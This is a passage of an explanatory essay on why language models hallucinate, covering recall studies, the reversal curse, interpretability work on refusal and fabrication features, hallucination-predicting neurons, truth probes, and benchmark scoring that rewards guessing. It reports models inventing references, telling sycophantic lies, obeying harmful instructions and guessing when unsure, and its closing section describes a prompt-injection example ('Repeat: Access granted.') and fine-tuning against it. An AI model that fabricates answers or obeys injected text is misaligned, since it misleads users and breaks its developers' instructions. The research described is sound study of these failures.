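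The architecture did matter when the models only had to retrieve a birth year stated in the prompt. With 500 unrelated tokens mixed in, every linear model did worse than the Transformers of its size, even though some matched or beat them on standard benchmarks. A linear model must compress all earlier text into a fixed-size memory, while attention can access each earlier position. Giving up attention would therefore probably increase errors about the contents of a prompt, and it would not supply a birthday missing from the training text.

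## Facts that are stored but not used, and the signals that decide whether to answer

A model can answer wrongly because a fact is missing from its weights or because it failed to retrieve a fact it had stored, and the wrong answer alone is not enough to tell which. More training text or a larger model can supply a missing fact, but a retrieval failure may need a different remedy. A model can also go wrong before it retrieves anything, by answering when it should have said it didn't know.

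### Encoding and recall

For the Google Research study *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of the facts is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again.

Two of the ten questions test encoding, meaning whether the fact is in the weights. They give the model the Wikipedia text up to just before Paterson's name. The model continues the sentence in one and answers a question about the bassist in the other. Four questions test recall without that text. Two direct questions ask for the bassist's name in different wordings, and two reverse questions give his name and ask for the band. The last four are multiple-choice versions of the recall questions.

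Each model answered every question eight times and passed a question if it gave more right answers than wrong ones. The researchers counted a fact as encoded if the model passed at least one of the two encoding questions, and as known if it passed all four recall questions. They tested recall both with and without thinking. They tested encoding only without thinking, so that a model could not work out the missing name step by step. The table gives the percentage of facts in each group for four of the 13 models.

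| Model | Not encoded | Recalled directly | Recalled only with thinking | Encoded but never recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

The rows add up to slightly less than 100 because thinking sometimes led a model to the right answer on a fact it had not encoded. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall about a quarter of them and GPT-5 about a third.

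The researchers conclude that making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve recall, though their figures suggest that it does improve recall in the Gemma 3 family. The 1B model directly recalled about 6 percent of the facts it had encoded, and the 27B model about 47 percent. Facts that were encoded but not recalled still made up a larger share of all facts for the 27B model, because it had encoded so many more.

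With thinking, models trained to think recalled 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Their answers also became more consistent, which would not happen if thinking only made answers more varied and so made one of the eight more likely to be right by luck. The answers of the Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to think and were only told to reason step by step, became less consistent.

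The researchers believe that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve facts it has stored. A model asked where Oasis played their first show might first write about the band's early years in Manchester, and these details could help it retrieve the answer, a club called the Boardwalk. In the key-and-value account of memory, the added details may form a better key. Inference is hard to rule out completely, though, because a model that has stored the Boardwalk as a Manchester club where new bands played could also guess the answer from that.

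### The reversal curse

Reverse questions cause many of the recall failures. GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9 percent of the facts it had encoded, but both reverse questions for only 74 percent. This is a mild form of the reversal curse, which Berglund and colleagues documented in 2023. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that learns "Alice's husband is Bob" and then cannot say who Bob's wife is.

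Swapping the two names is a fair test only if the reversed statement follows from the original, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out. For example, "Alice's husband is Bob" implies that Bob's wife is Alice, but "Rex is a dog" does not imply that every dog is Rex.

The training objective offers a simple explanation for reversal failures. When the model predicts "Bob" in "Alice's husband is Bob", the earlier words include "Alice", so training strengthens the path from Alice to Bob. When it predicts "Alice", it has not yet reached "Bob", so the sentence doesn't train the path from Bob to Alice. A controlled study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026), supports this account. Its models failed because of the order of the training text, not because they hadn't learned what an inverse relation means.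 When the text stated facts in both orders, accuracy was nearly the same in both directions.

Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on facts stated in one direction, and it answered almost no reverse questions. When they prepared the training data differently, it answered half of them. GPT-5's nine-point gap is much smaller, perhaps because many well-known facts appear on the web in both orders.

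The gap disappeared when the models chose from four possible answers. Reverse questions were then easier than direct ones for nine of the 13 models, and about as hard for the other four. The Google researchers take this as evidence that the models have learned the association in both directions and only have trouble producing the answer.

However, listing choices changes the task. Once "Love and Money" is an option, a model can start from the band and check whether its bassist was Bobby Paterson, which is the direction it learned. Multiple-choice success therefore shows that the fact is in the weights, but not that the weights store a link from Paterson to the band.

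*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) found evidence that models store the two directions of a fact separately. The paper studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a sentence and having the model fill them in. These methods worked only when the model had to predict the first name as well as the second. Even then, the models' internal activity looked more like two separate entries for a fact than one entry usable in either direction.

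If ordinary models store facts in the same way, a model that fails a reversed question has the forward entry but lacks the reverse one. Thinking could compensate by letting the model propose several bands and check each one. With thinking, GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions fell from nine points to two.

### How the definitions affect the recall gap

The test for encoding is much easier to pass than the test for knowledge, because a model needs to pass only one of two encoding questions but all four recall questions. Suppose a model had an independent 90 percent chance of passing each question. It would pass the encoding test for 99 percent of facts and the knowledge test for only 66 percent. This would look like a large recall problem even though all the questions were equally hard.

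Answers about the same fact are not independent, so the real effect is probably smaller. GPT-5's results give a better idea of its size. The model directly recalled about 65 percent of its encoded facts under the full definition, which requires answers in both directions, but 83 percent counting only the direct questions. That requirement therefore accounts for about half of its recall gap. Question wording mattered much less, with no significant effect in any of 104 comparisons.

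The encoding questions may also give too much help. The Wikipedia text before the missing name averages about 100 words, and a model might infer the answer from it without having stored the fact. The researchers tried to exclude facts that were easy to guess, and Gemma 3 1B passed on only 14 percent of facts given the same text, so the text is rarely enough to infer the answer. But a stronger model may infer more from it. Repeating the test with facts that postdate a model's training data would show how often the text is enough.

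The facts also come from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which training corpora usually include and other websites often repeat. A figure of 95 to 98 percent for these facts is weak evidence about birthdays that appear once on the web or not at all, and the theorems about missing facts still apply to those birthdays.

### A default refusal and what suppresses it

An assistant should decline to answer when it lacks the relevant fact. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, does this. The study uses a second network that approximates Haiku's feed-forward layers with 30 million features, each of which is active on only a few inputs and often matches a recognizable concept. The researchers traced which features strengthen or weaken others, then changed those features in Haiku itself to see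 whether its output changed as expected.

One example is Michael Batkin, a name Haiku does not recognize. Given the plain text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, it apologized and said it could not find a record of him. The weights were the same in both cases, so the chat format caused the different response.

The chat format activates a group of "can't answer" features that push the model toward an apology, so the model declines by default. An unfamiliar name activates these features further, while a familiar one suppresses them. For example, when the user asks about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball".

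Several interventions supported this account. When the researchers activated the known-answer features for the question about Batkin, Haiku named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they inhibited those features for the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave an uncertain reply such as "Underspecified".

However, activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model decline to answer about Jordan. The researchers had to change features by far more than their normal activity to get clear effects. They think they have found only part of the mechanism, and their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

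The same circuit can produce a fabrication when the model recognizes a name but lacks the fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The features for known people and known answers were weakly active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they suppressed the "can't answer" features, so the model produced a plausible title from Karpathy's field. When the researchers strongly inhibited the known-answer features, the model eventually declined to answer.

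Haiku also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, but made one up when his colleagues activated the known-answer features. This suggests that limited memory is not the only cause of invented references. Whether the model answers seems to depend partly on how familiar it is with the author, and it can be familiar with an author without having stored any of their titles.

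### Steering the sense of familiarity

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then looked for features active almost exclusively on one group. One feature responded to the film "12 Angry Men" and the song "Yellow Submarine", and another to the nonexistent "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

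To test what these features do, the researchers strengthened them while the chat version of Gemma 2 2B processed questions about 100 unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the model refuse almost every time. It could also make the model refuse to answer a question about a famous basketball player. Changing the weights so that no component could write to this feature's direction greatly reduced refusals.

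Strengthening the "known" feature had a weaker effect. It reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it made the model invent details about a nonexistent player, Wilson Brown. All of these effects were smaller in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added signal was about twice as large as the residual stream it was added to, so the experiment shows that the features can control refusal, but it does not show how much they usually contribute to it.

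The "unknown" feature also interferes with recall. In Gemma 2 2B, the later attention heads that retrieve facts about a name gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature at a known name, the heads gave it less weight. A model that wrongly treats a name as unfamiliar might therefore fail to retrieve a fact it has stored, but the study did not test how often this happens.

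Ferrando and colleagues found the features with a tool trained on the base model, but they also controlled refusals in the chat model. Pretraining therefore seems to produce the familiarity signal, and post-training connects it to refusal. This fits the earlier result from Zucchet and colleagues, whose models had no post-training but were less confident about unfamiliar people than about people they had learned about.

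Familiarity with a name is still a poor guide to whether the model has stored a particular fact about it. Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a feature that separated right answers from wrong ones in an older chat model, Gemma 2B. The best one had an AUROC of 0.73. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen wrong answer than to a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

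### Neurons that predict false answers

In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues at Tsinghua University looked for individual feed-forward neurons that predict hallucination. They had each model answer each trivia question ten times, then kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without ever declining to answer. They then measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output as the model wrote the words of the answer itself.

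Gao and colleagues selected the neurons with sparse logistic regression, which gives each neuron a weight and predicts a hallucination from the weighted sum of the neurons' contributions. Training minimizes the prediction error plus a penalty, λΣ|θⱼ|, where θⱼ is the weight of neuron j and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Because every nonzero weight adds to the penalty, most weights end up at exactly zero. Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. They made up less than 0.1 percent of the neurons in most of the models.

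The researchers tested the resulting detectors on new trivia questions, on biomedical questions and on questions about invented things, such as a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the percentage of answers each detector classified correctly. The figures in parentheses are for detectors built from the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Biomedical | Invented things |
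|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4 (61.7) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0 (61.1) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9 (62.0) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6 (65.2) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1 (56.1) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7 (68.4) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

H-Neurons did better than random neurons in every case except one. On questions about invented things, the detector for Llama 3.1 8B was right only 43.1 percent of the time, worse than guessing. The neurons that predicted its wrong trivia answers evidently did not predict its fabrications. This result is an exception to Gao and colleagues' claim that their detectors are robust across all these settings.

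Gao and colleagues also applied the detectors, without retraining, to the base version of each model. The detectors still separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, with an AUROC above 0.86 on trivia for the Mistral models. In most of the models, instruction tuning changed the H-Neurons' weights less than those of typical neurons. The signal therefore existed before post-training, but these results do not show which part of pretraining produced it. Gao and colleagues attribute it to the next-token objective.

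### From prediction to cause

A neuron can predict errors without causing them. For example, a neuron that responds to rare names would be active before many wrong answers, because models store fewer facts about people with rare names, but switching it off wouldn't add the missing facts. To test whether H-Neurons affect behavior, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activity by factors from 0 (off) to 3.

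The researchers expected H-Neurons to promote "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for even when it is false or harmful. They measured this with four tests:

- whether the model accepts a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- whether it follows a passage containing false information
- whether it gives up a correct answer when the user doubts it
- whether it obeys harmful instructions

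Compliance generally rose as the researchers amplified the neurons. It rose by an average of about 3.0 percentage points per unit of scaling in the three smaller models and 2.4 in the three larger ones, though not always steadily. In Gemma 3 4B, for example, the tendency to give in to a doubtful user first rose and then fell.

These results are evidence that the neurons influence compliance, but weaker evidence about hallucination. None of the four tests measures how often the model invents an answer to an ordinary factual question. The second test instructs the model to answer from the false passage, so a model that does so is following its instructions. If the passage takes precedence over outside facts, as in the Sherlock Holmes example, the model's answer is not a hallucination. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that suppressing the neurons alone is not enough to control hallucination without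 making the model less useful.

In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the work on Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of it. Their detectors also worked, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But switching off the nine neurons they found for trivia lowered Gemma's accuracy from 49.6 to 47.2 percent. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent, so much of the drop may not be specific to these nine.

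We would not expect accuracy to fall after removing a cause of false answers. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so accuracy may have fallen because the model declined more often, which would fit the idea of over-compliance. The intervention may also have damaged the model's general abilities, which they did not test.

They also found that the method does not pick out a unique set of neurons. Of the 22 neurons it selected across three sets of questions, 19 were strongly correlated with neurons it had left out. When two neurons are almost always active together, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and small differences in the data can determine which. The selected sets overlapped only moderately when the researchers repeated the selection on resampled data. The signal seems to be spread over many neurons, and the method selects only some of them.

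The neurons also differ between subject areas. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors in six areas for five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on questions from the same area and 0.563 on questions from the others. They conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature. However, their areas included judging the tone of financial news and finding security flaws in code. Mistakes on these tasks are wrong judgments, not false memories, so there is little reason to expect the same neurons to predict both kinds of error. When Cavus and colleagues tested only factual questions, detectors did transfer between question sets, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87.

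### Whether truth probes generalize

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Truth probes are trained to predict whether a statement is true, or whether the model's own answer is correct. If one probe worked on every kind of question, that would be good evidence that models represent truth in a general way, and developers could use the probe to catch hallucinations.

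Truth probes have had mixed success in generalizing. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), one early set of probes separated true statements from false ones but failed on negated versions of the same statements. Later probes worked on new topics and sentence structures. Probes trained on a single task often failed on others, but training on more than 40 datasets improved transfer.

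*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama 3.3 70B. Its probes were nearly perfect on the kind of truth they were trained on and transferred well among five kinds, but they missed sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each. A general signal therefore seems to exist, but a probe trained on narrow examples may instead learn something that only correlates with truth in those examples. Transfer between sycophantic lies and other falsehoods was much better in base models than in chat models, so post-training appears to make models represent the two more differently.

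*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that if the true answer is also the expected answer in every training example, nobody can tell which of the two a probe has learned to read.

Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to remove such shortcuts. If a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, for example, an ordinary probe can score well just by detecting length. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to detect whether that word correctly described the answer. Each word followed right and wrong answers equally often, so neither the answer's length nor the added word alone could reveal whether the word was correct.

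They trained these probes on trivia questions, using three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, and tested them on two new question sets, HaluEval and PopQA. Their AUROC was 0.68 to 0.74 on HaluEval and 0.57 to 0.68 on PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects. Ordinary probes did better on the original trivia questions in two of the three models, but the new probes did better in five of the six tests on new questions. This would be expected if ordinary probes rely partly on shortcuts. But the two kinds of probe also read the model's activity at different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

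These probes are too weak to decide reliably whether a model should answer. At an AUROC of 0.57, a probe shown one right answer and one wrong answer would rank them correctly only 57 times in 100. The PopQA scores may be low partly because the researchers counted requests for clarification as wrong answers. But the signal also seems harder to read for obscure subjects. When the researchers reduced Gemma 2 2B's activity from 2,304 dimensions to the 16 strongest, the probe kept about three-quarters of its advantage over chance on HaluEval, but its PopQA score became indistinguishable from chance.

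## How fine-tuning and test scoring preserve guessing

Post-training can teach an assistant to decline questions it can't answer, as it did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Assistants still guess, partly because of the examples developers fine-tune them on and partly because of the tests developers use to compare them.

### Fine-tuning on facts the model lacks

People who write fine-tuning examples rarely know which facts the base model has stored. If an example gives the correct location of an obscure town, but the model hasn't stored it, training pushes the model to state something it has no basis for. Several researchers had conjectured that this teaches models to hallucinate.

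In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the conjecture on PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They first measured what the model already knew, using questions about facts in Wikidata, such as where a place is or who founded an organization. They asked each question ten times, each time with a different set of worked examples, and recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 random samples. They called a fact unknown if none of these 170 answers was correct, which happened for 36 percent of the questions. For 24 percent, the most probable answer was right all ten times.

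The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Leaving out the unknown examples made almost no difference at that stage. After 50 passes the model had memorized every example, and the unknown ones had clearly lowered its accuracy. A simple formula fits the results fairly well:

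accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts the model has learned, and u is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. Learning unknown facts that make up another tenth of the training set lowers the model's accuracy on other questions by about 0.8 percentage points. On seven kinds of question that never appeared in fine-tuning, the effects had the same direction but were less than half as large.

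Gekhman and colleagues conclude that the model probably learns to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support. Their numbers also fit a simpler explanation, that learning new facts damages the model's memory of old ones, as it did in Zucchet and colleagues' experiments with synthetic biographies. On questions the base model had always answered correctly, a version fine-tuned only on unknown facts scored 95.6 percent at the best stopping point and 55.8 percent after 50 passes through the training data. It answered every question at both points, so its score fell because it had lost access to facts it knew, not because it had become more willing to answer.

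Other work gives more direct evidence of a learned behavior. According to Gekhman and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues found that when a fine-tuned model meets an unfamiliar question, its response resembles the ones it saw for unfamiliar questions in fine-tuning. If those responses were confident answers, it will tend to answer confidently again. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding by Sun and colleagues (2025) that after a model learned new facts, the answers it had learned became much more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned that someone was born in Tromsø might then name Tromsø as the birthplace of other people.

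Developers can drop the unknown examples or relabel them. Gekhman and colleagues took a training set that was half unknown facts and replaced the answers to those facts with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right, and its accuracy on the questions it answered was the same after 50 passes through the training set. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers, 22 wrong ones and 41 abstentions. The model trained on the original answers got 43 right and 57 wrong. Relabeling cut the errors by more than half, but the relabeled model would score lower on a test that counts only right answers.

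These results all come from one model and short questions. Checking 170 answers per example also takes a lot of computation, and it is harder to tell whether a model "knows" a long answer with many claims.

### When a guess beats "I don't know"

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with probability p of being right therefore earns p points on average. It can never score lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average whenever p is above zero. In the example with 100 birthdays, a model that abstains on the 20 unknown people scores 80. If it guesses a date for each, it scores 80.05 on average but makes about 20 false statements.

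Now suppose a wrong answer costs L points. A guess earns 1 with probability p and −L with probability 1 − p, so its average score is p − L(1 − p). This is above zero only if

p > L/(1 + L)

Kalai and colleagues call this threshold t. With L = 3, t is 0.75. A model that is 80 percent sure of an answer should give it, because answering scores 0.8 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.2 on average. At 70 percent it should abstain, because answering scores 0.7 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.2 on average. On the birthday test, abstaining still scores 80, while guessing lowers the average to about 20. A test can create the same incentive without negative scores by giving 1 for a right answer, 0.75 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Subtracting 0.75 from each and multiplying by four gives the original scores of 1, 0 and −3.

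Kalai and colleagues examined ten prominent tests in 2025 and found that nine gave no credit for saying "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, replies that do not help the user score 3 or 4 and fair replies with some hallucinations score 5 or 6, so saying "I don't know" may still score lower than a fabricated answer.

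Kalai and colleagues ran two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and the results clearly show the effect on rankings. In the table, "told to guess" means the prompt said only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess if unsure. The figures are percentages of all questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
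| GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini is more accurate but makes almost four times as many errors as GPT-5-mini. A penalty of only a tenth of a point for each wrong answer would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini was also more accurate. The last row suggests that GPT-5-mini had chosen well when to abstain. It gained only about six right answers by answering about 62 more questions in every 100, so it had mostly been declining questions on which its guesses are right about one time in ten.

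### Stating the scoring rule in the question

A developer who finds a way to reduce hallucination will be reluctant to adopt it if it lowers the model's headline score. Kalai and colleagues tested whether changing the scoring would remove this obstacle, using SimpleQA, four leading models and a consistency check. In this check, the model answers a question twice and judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first answer. Otherwise, it says "I don't know".

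They ran the test first with the plain questions and then with the scoring rule added to each, which they call an open rubric. The table gives percentages of all questions, first without the check and then with it. The wrong-answer figures are calculated from the published scores with penalties of 0 and 1.

| Model | Right, plain question | Wrong, plain question | Right, rule stated, no penalty |
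|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 71 → 73 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 50 → 51 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 49 → 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 46 → 47 |

On plain questions, the check removed between a third and two-thirds of the errors but lowered every model's accuracy. The check improved every model's score when the scoring rule was stated, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 0, 1, 3 or 9.

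The reversal at zero penalty is less striking because the consistency check worked differently there. Abstaining has no benefit when wrong answers carry no penalty, so the model chose the better of its two answers and never abstained. With a penalty of 1, the check also raised every model's score on the plain questions, so a penalty is enough to favor the check even when the question doesn't state it. Stating the penalty lets a single model guess on one test and abstain on another. Without the consistency check, GPT-5's score with a penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the question stated the penalty.

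The experiment shows which of two systems a scoring method ranks higher. It did not train any models, so it does not directly show how scores affect the way developers build assistants. Such an effect is a reasonable inference, since companies advertise these scores and use them to choose between versions. Real users also seldom say how serious an error would be, so an assistant that has learned to obey a stated penalty still needs a sensible default for questions without one.

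### What reinforcement learning rewards

In reinforcement learning, the grader's scores directly determine how training changes the model. Suppose an assistant attempts a question ten times, abstaining four times and guessing six times, with one guess right. Under right-or-wrong grading, the guesses average 1/6 of a point and the abstentions score zero, so training makes guessing more likely. If each wrong answer instead loses 3 points, the guesses average −2.3 and training makes abstention more likely. If all six guesses are wrong and there is no penalty for errors, every attempt scores zero. Training then favors neither response, and a habit of guessing left over from pretraining or fine-tuning remains.

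The measured effects of fine-tuning are mixed. Kalai and colleagues cite studies in which reinforcement learning from human or AI feedback reduced some hallucinations, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But the training text usually contains the correct answer to a common misconception, so a model can improve on these questions without learning to abstain. GPT-4, by contrast, became less calibrated after reinforcement learning, which left it with a poorer basis for deciding when to abstain.

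Models trained to think before answering also differ widely in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI's o4-mini declined 3 percent of the SimpleQA questions, while its GPT-5-mini, also a thinking model, declined 63 percent. Developers train such models heavily on problems with checkable answers, where right-or-wrong grading is the natural choice and could encourage them all to guess. Comparing these two models cannot isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because their pretraining and fine-tuning may differ as well. To measure that effect, a developer would have to train copies of one model on the same questions with different penalties for wrong answers and compare how often each copy abstains.

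### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Published hallucination rates for current models look contradictory until one checks what each divides by. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced a test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering. Their company, the independent tester Artificial Analysis, removed the questions that had become too easy in October 2026. The revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, reports three figures:

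- accuracy, which is right answers divided by all questions
- the hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions
- a net score from −100 to 100, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones

Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting has the best accuracy, 79 percent, and the best net score, 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12 percent of the questions wrong. That is about 13 percent of the questions it tried to answer, but about 57 percent of those it did not get right, which is how Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate. Two versions of Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4 percent, followed by LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, at 8 percent. A low rate is therefore a poor measure of how much a model knows, and a model that declined every question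 would have a rate of zero.

A high hallucination rate does not prove that a model guesses recklessly either. A model that was 90 percent sure of every answer, and right 90 percent of the time, would have a hallucination rate of 100 percent, because every miss would be a wrong answer. It should still answer every question unless an error lost it more than nine points.

The same arithmetic helps compare versions of a model. On the older questions, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 had a hallucination rate of 72.6 percent, up from 63.6 percent for Fable 5, while accuracy rose from 65.4 to 67.2 percent. Wrong answers rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 percent of all questions, so the net score stayed level. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when uncertain than Opus 4.8 did. Its accuracy was 7 points higher, and its hallucination rate was 14 points higher, at 50 percent.

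Readers cannot detect such changes from accuracy figures alone. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that accuracy on SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA, rose from 54.5 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 72.1 percent with Gemini 3 Pro. Accuracy here is also the share of all questions answered correctly, so the remaining 27.9 percent for Gemini 3 Pro could be errors, abstentions or a mix of both.

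### How much the incentives explain

Kalai and colleagues present scoring as the main reason that hallucination survives post-training. The rankings of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini show that scoring can reward guessing. The Claude models fit this pattern, since newer versions gained accuracy while answering more of the questions they were unsure about. But the Gemini 4 models have very low hallucination rates in the same market, so the incentive to guess does not force developers to build models that guess. The incentive has also weakened a little since the 2025 survey, because at least one prominent ranking now includes a test that penalizes errors. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists that test, AA-Omniscience, as one of nine in the company's headline index.

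Incentives at test time cannot be the whole explanation, because models also guess when declining would score better. In the SimpleQA experiment, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check when the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 for a wrong answer, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a model should answer only when it has a better than 75 percent chance of being right, but a negative score means that fewer than 75 percent of its answers were right. The models generally abstained more as the penalty rose, so the instruction had an effect, but it was too small to prevent negative scores.

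Training on right-or-wrong scores could have produced that overconfidence, and if so, training with penalties might remove it. But some of it probably has other sources. The damage that Gekhman and colleagues measured came from fine-tuning on correct answers, with no test score involved, and the neurons that Gao and colleagues linked to over-compliance already predicted errors in base models. A penalty also works only as well as the model estimates its chance of being right. A model that mistakes a familiar name for a known answer, as Haiku did with Andrej Karpathy, can take a stated penalty fully into account and still answer because it overestimates that chance.

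## How a model loses hold of a goal given in text

A user's goal is only text in the prompt, and it can affect the output only through attention. Ordinary software can store a word limit in a variable and check every output against it, but a Transformer has no such variable. The tokens of "use at most fifty words" pass through the same layers as the article the user wants summarized, and their influence relative to the rest of the prompt depends on weights fixed during training.

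### Inferring the task

Most documents in a pretraining corpus don't state their purpose, so a model has to infer it to predict them well. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, describe this with a hidden variable θ, which stands for anything the writer knows and the model doesn't, such as the writer's intention. If θ has a limited number of possible values, the correct prediction is a weighted average over them:

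P(next word | text so far) = Σ P(next word | θ, text so far) × P(θ | text so far)

A language model doesn't calculate these terms separately. It learns the left side directly, but its predictions are accurate only if they shift as the text gives evidence of the writer's purpose.

An instruction is one piece of the evidence a model uses to infer its task. "Translate into Spanish" is usually clear, but if the sentence to translate is "What is the capital of France?", as in Brunello's example, the prompt also looks like a quiz. A model that gives the quiz reading a probability of 10 percent will answer "Paris" in about one of ten samples. Post-training makes the intended reading more probable, but the model still has to infer from the words what the instruction is and which text it applies to.

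An unusual request has to overcome a model's strong expectations about how text normally looks. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave six models pairs of contradictory instructions without indicating which took priority. All six favored writing in lowercase over capitals, and writing at least ten sentences over fewer than five. *Control Illusion* suggests that the models favor lowercase because it is so common in training text. Preferences about word count differed widely between models, so they probably depend more on how each developer trained its model.

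### Instructions and other text in one channel

An assistant's prompt usually combines text from several sources. The developer of an application writes a system prompt, which comes before the user's message. If the assistant uses tools, such as web search, their results go into the prompt too. Software joins these into one sequence of tokens, with special markers that identify the source of each part. The markers are tokens too, and the model has to learn what they imply.

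A model can easily confuse instructions with material to work on, because the same words can be either. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system prompt that asks for the verbs in a text, followed by the user text "Repeat: Access granted." The model should list the verbs, but it may repeat the phrase instead.

The researchers fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 3 8B on about 2,300 ambiguous examples of this kind. The response in each example treated the user's text as material for the task. In one, the system prompt asked for a classification, the user's text was "What if humans could live forever?", and the right response was "Hypothetical". After fine-tuning, the model resisted many attacks of a kind not included in training, and the model's success rate on one test rose from 10 to 90 percent.

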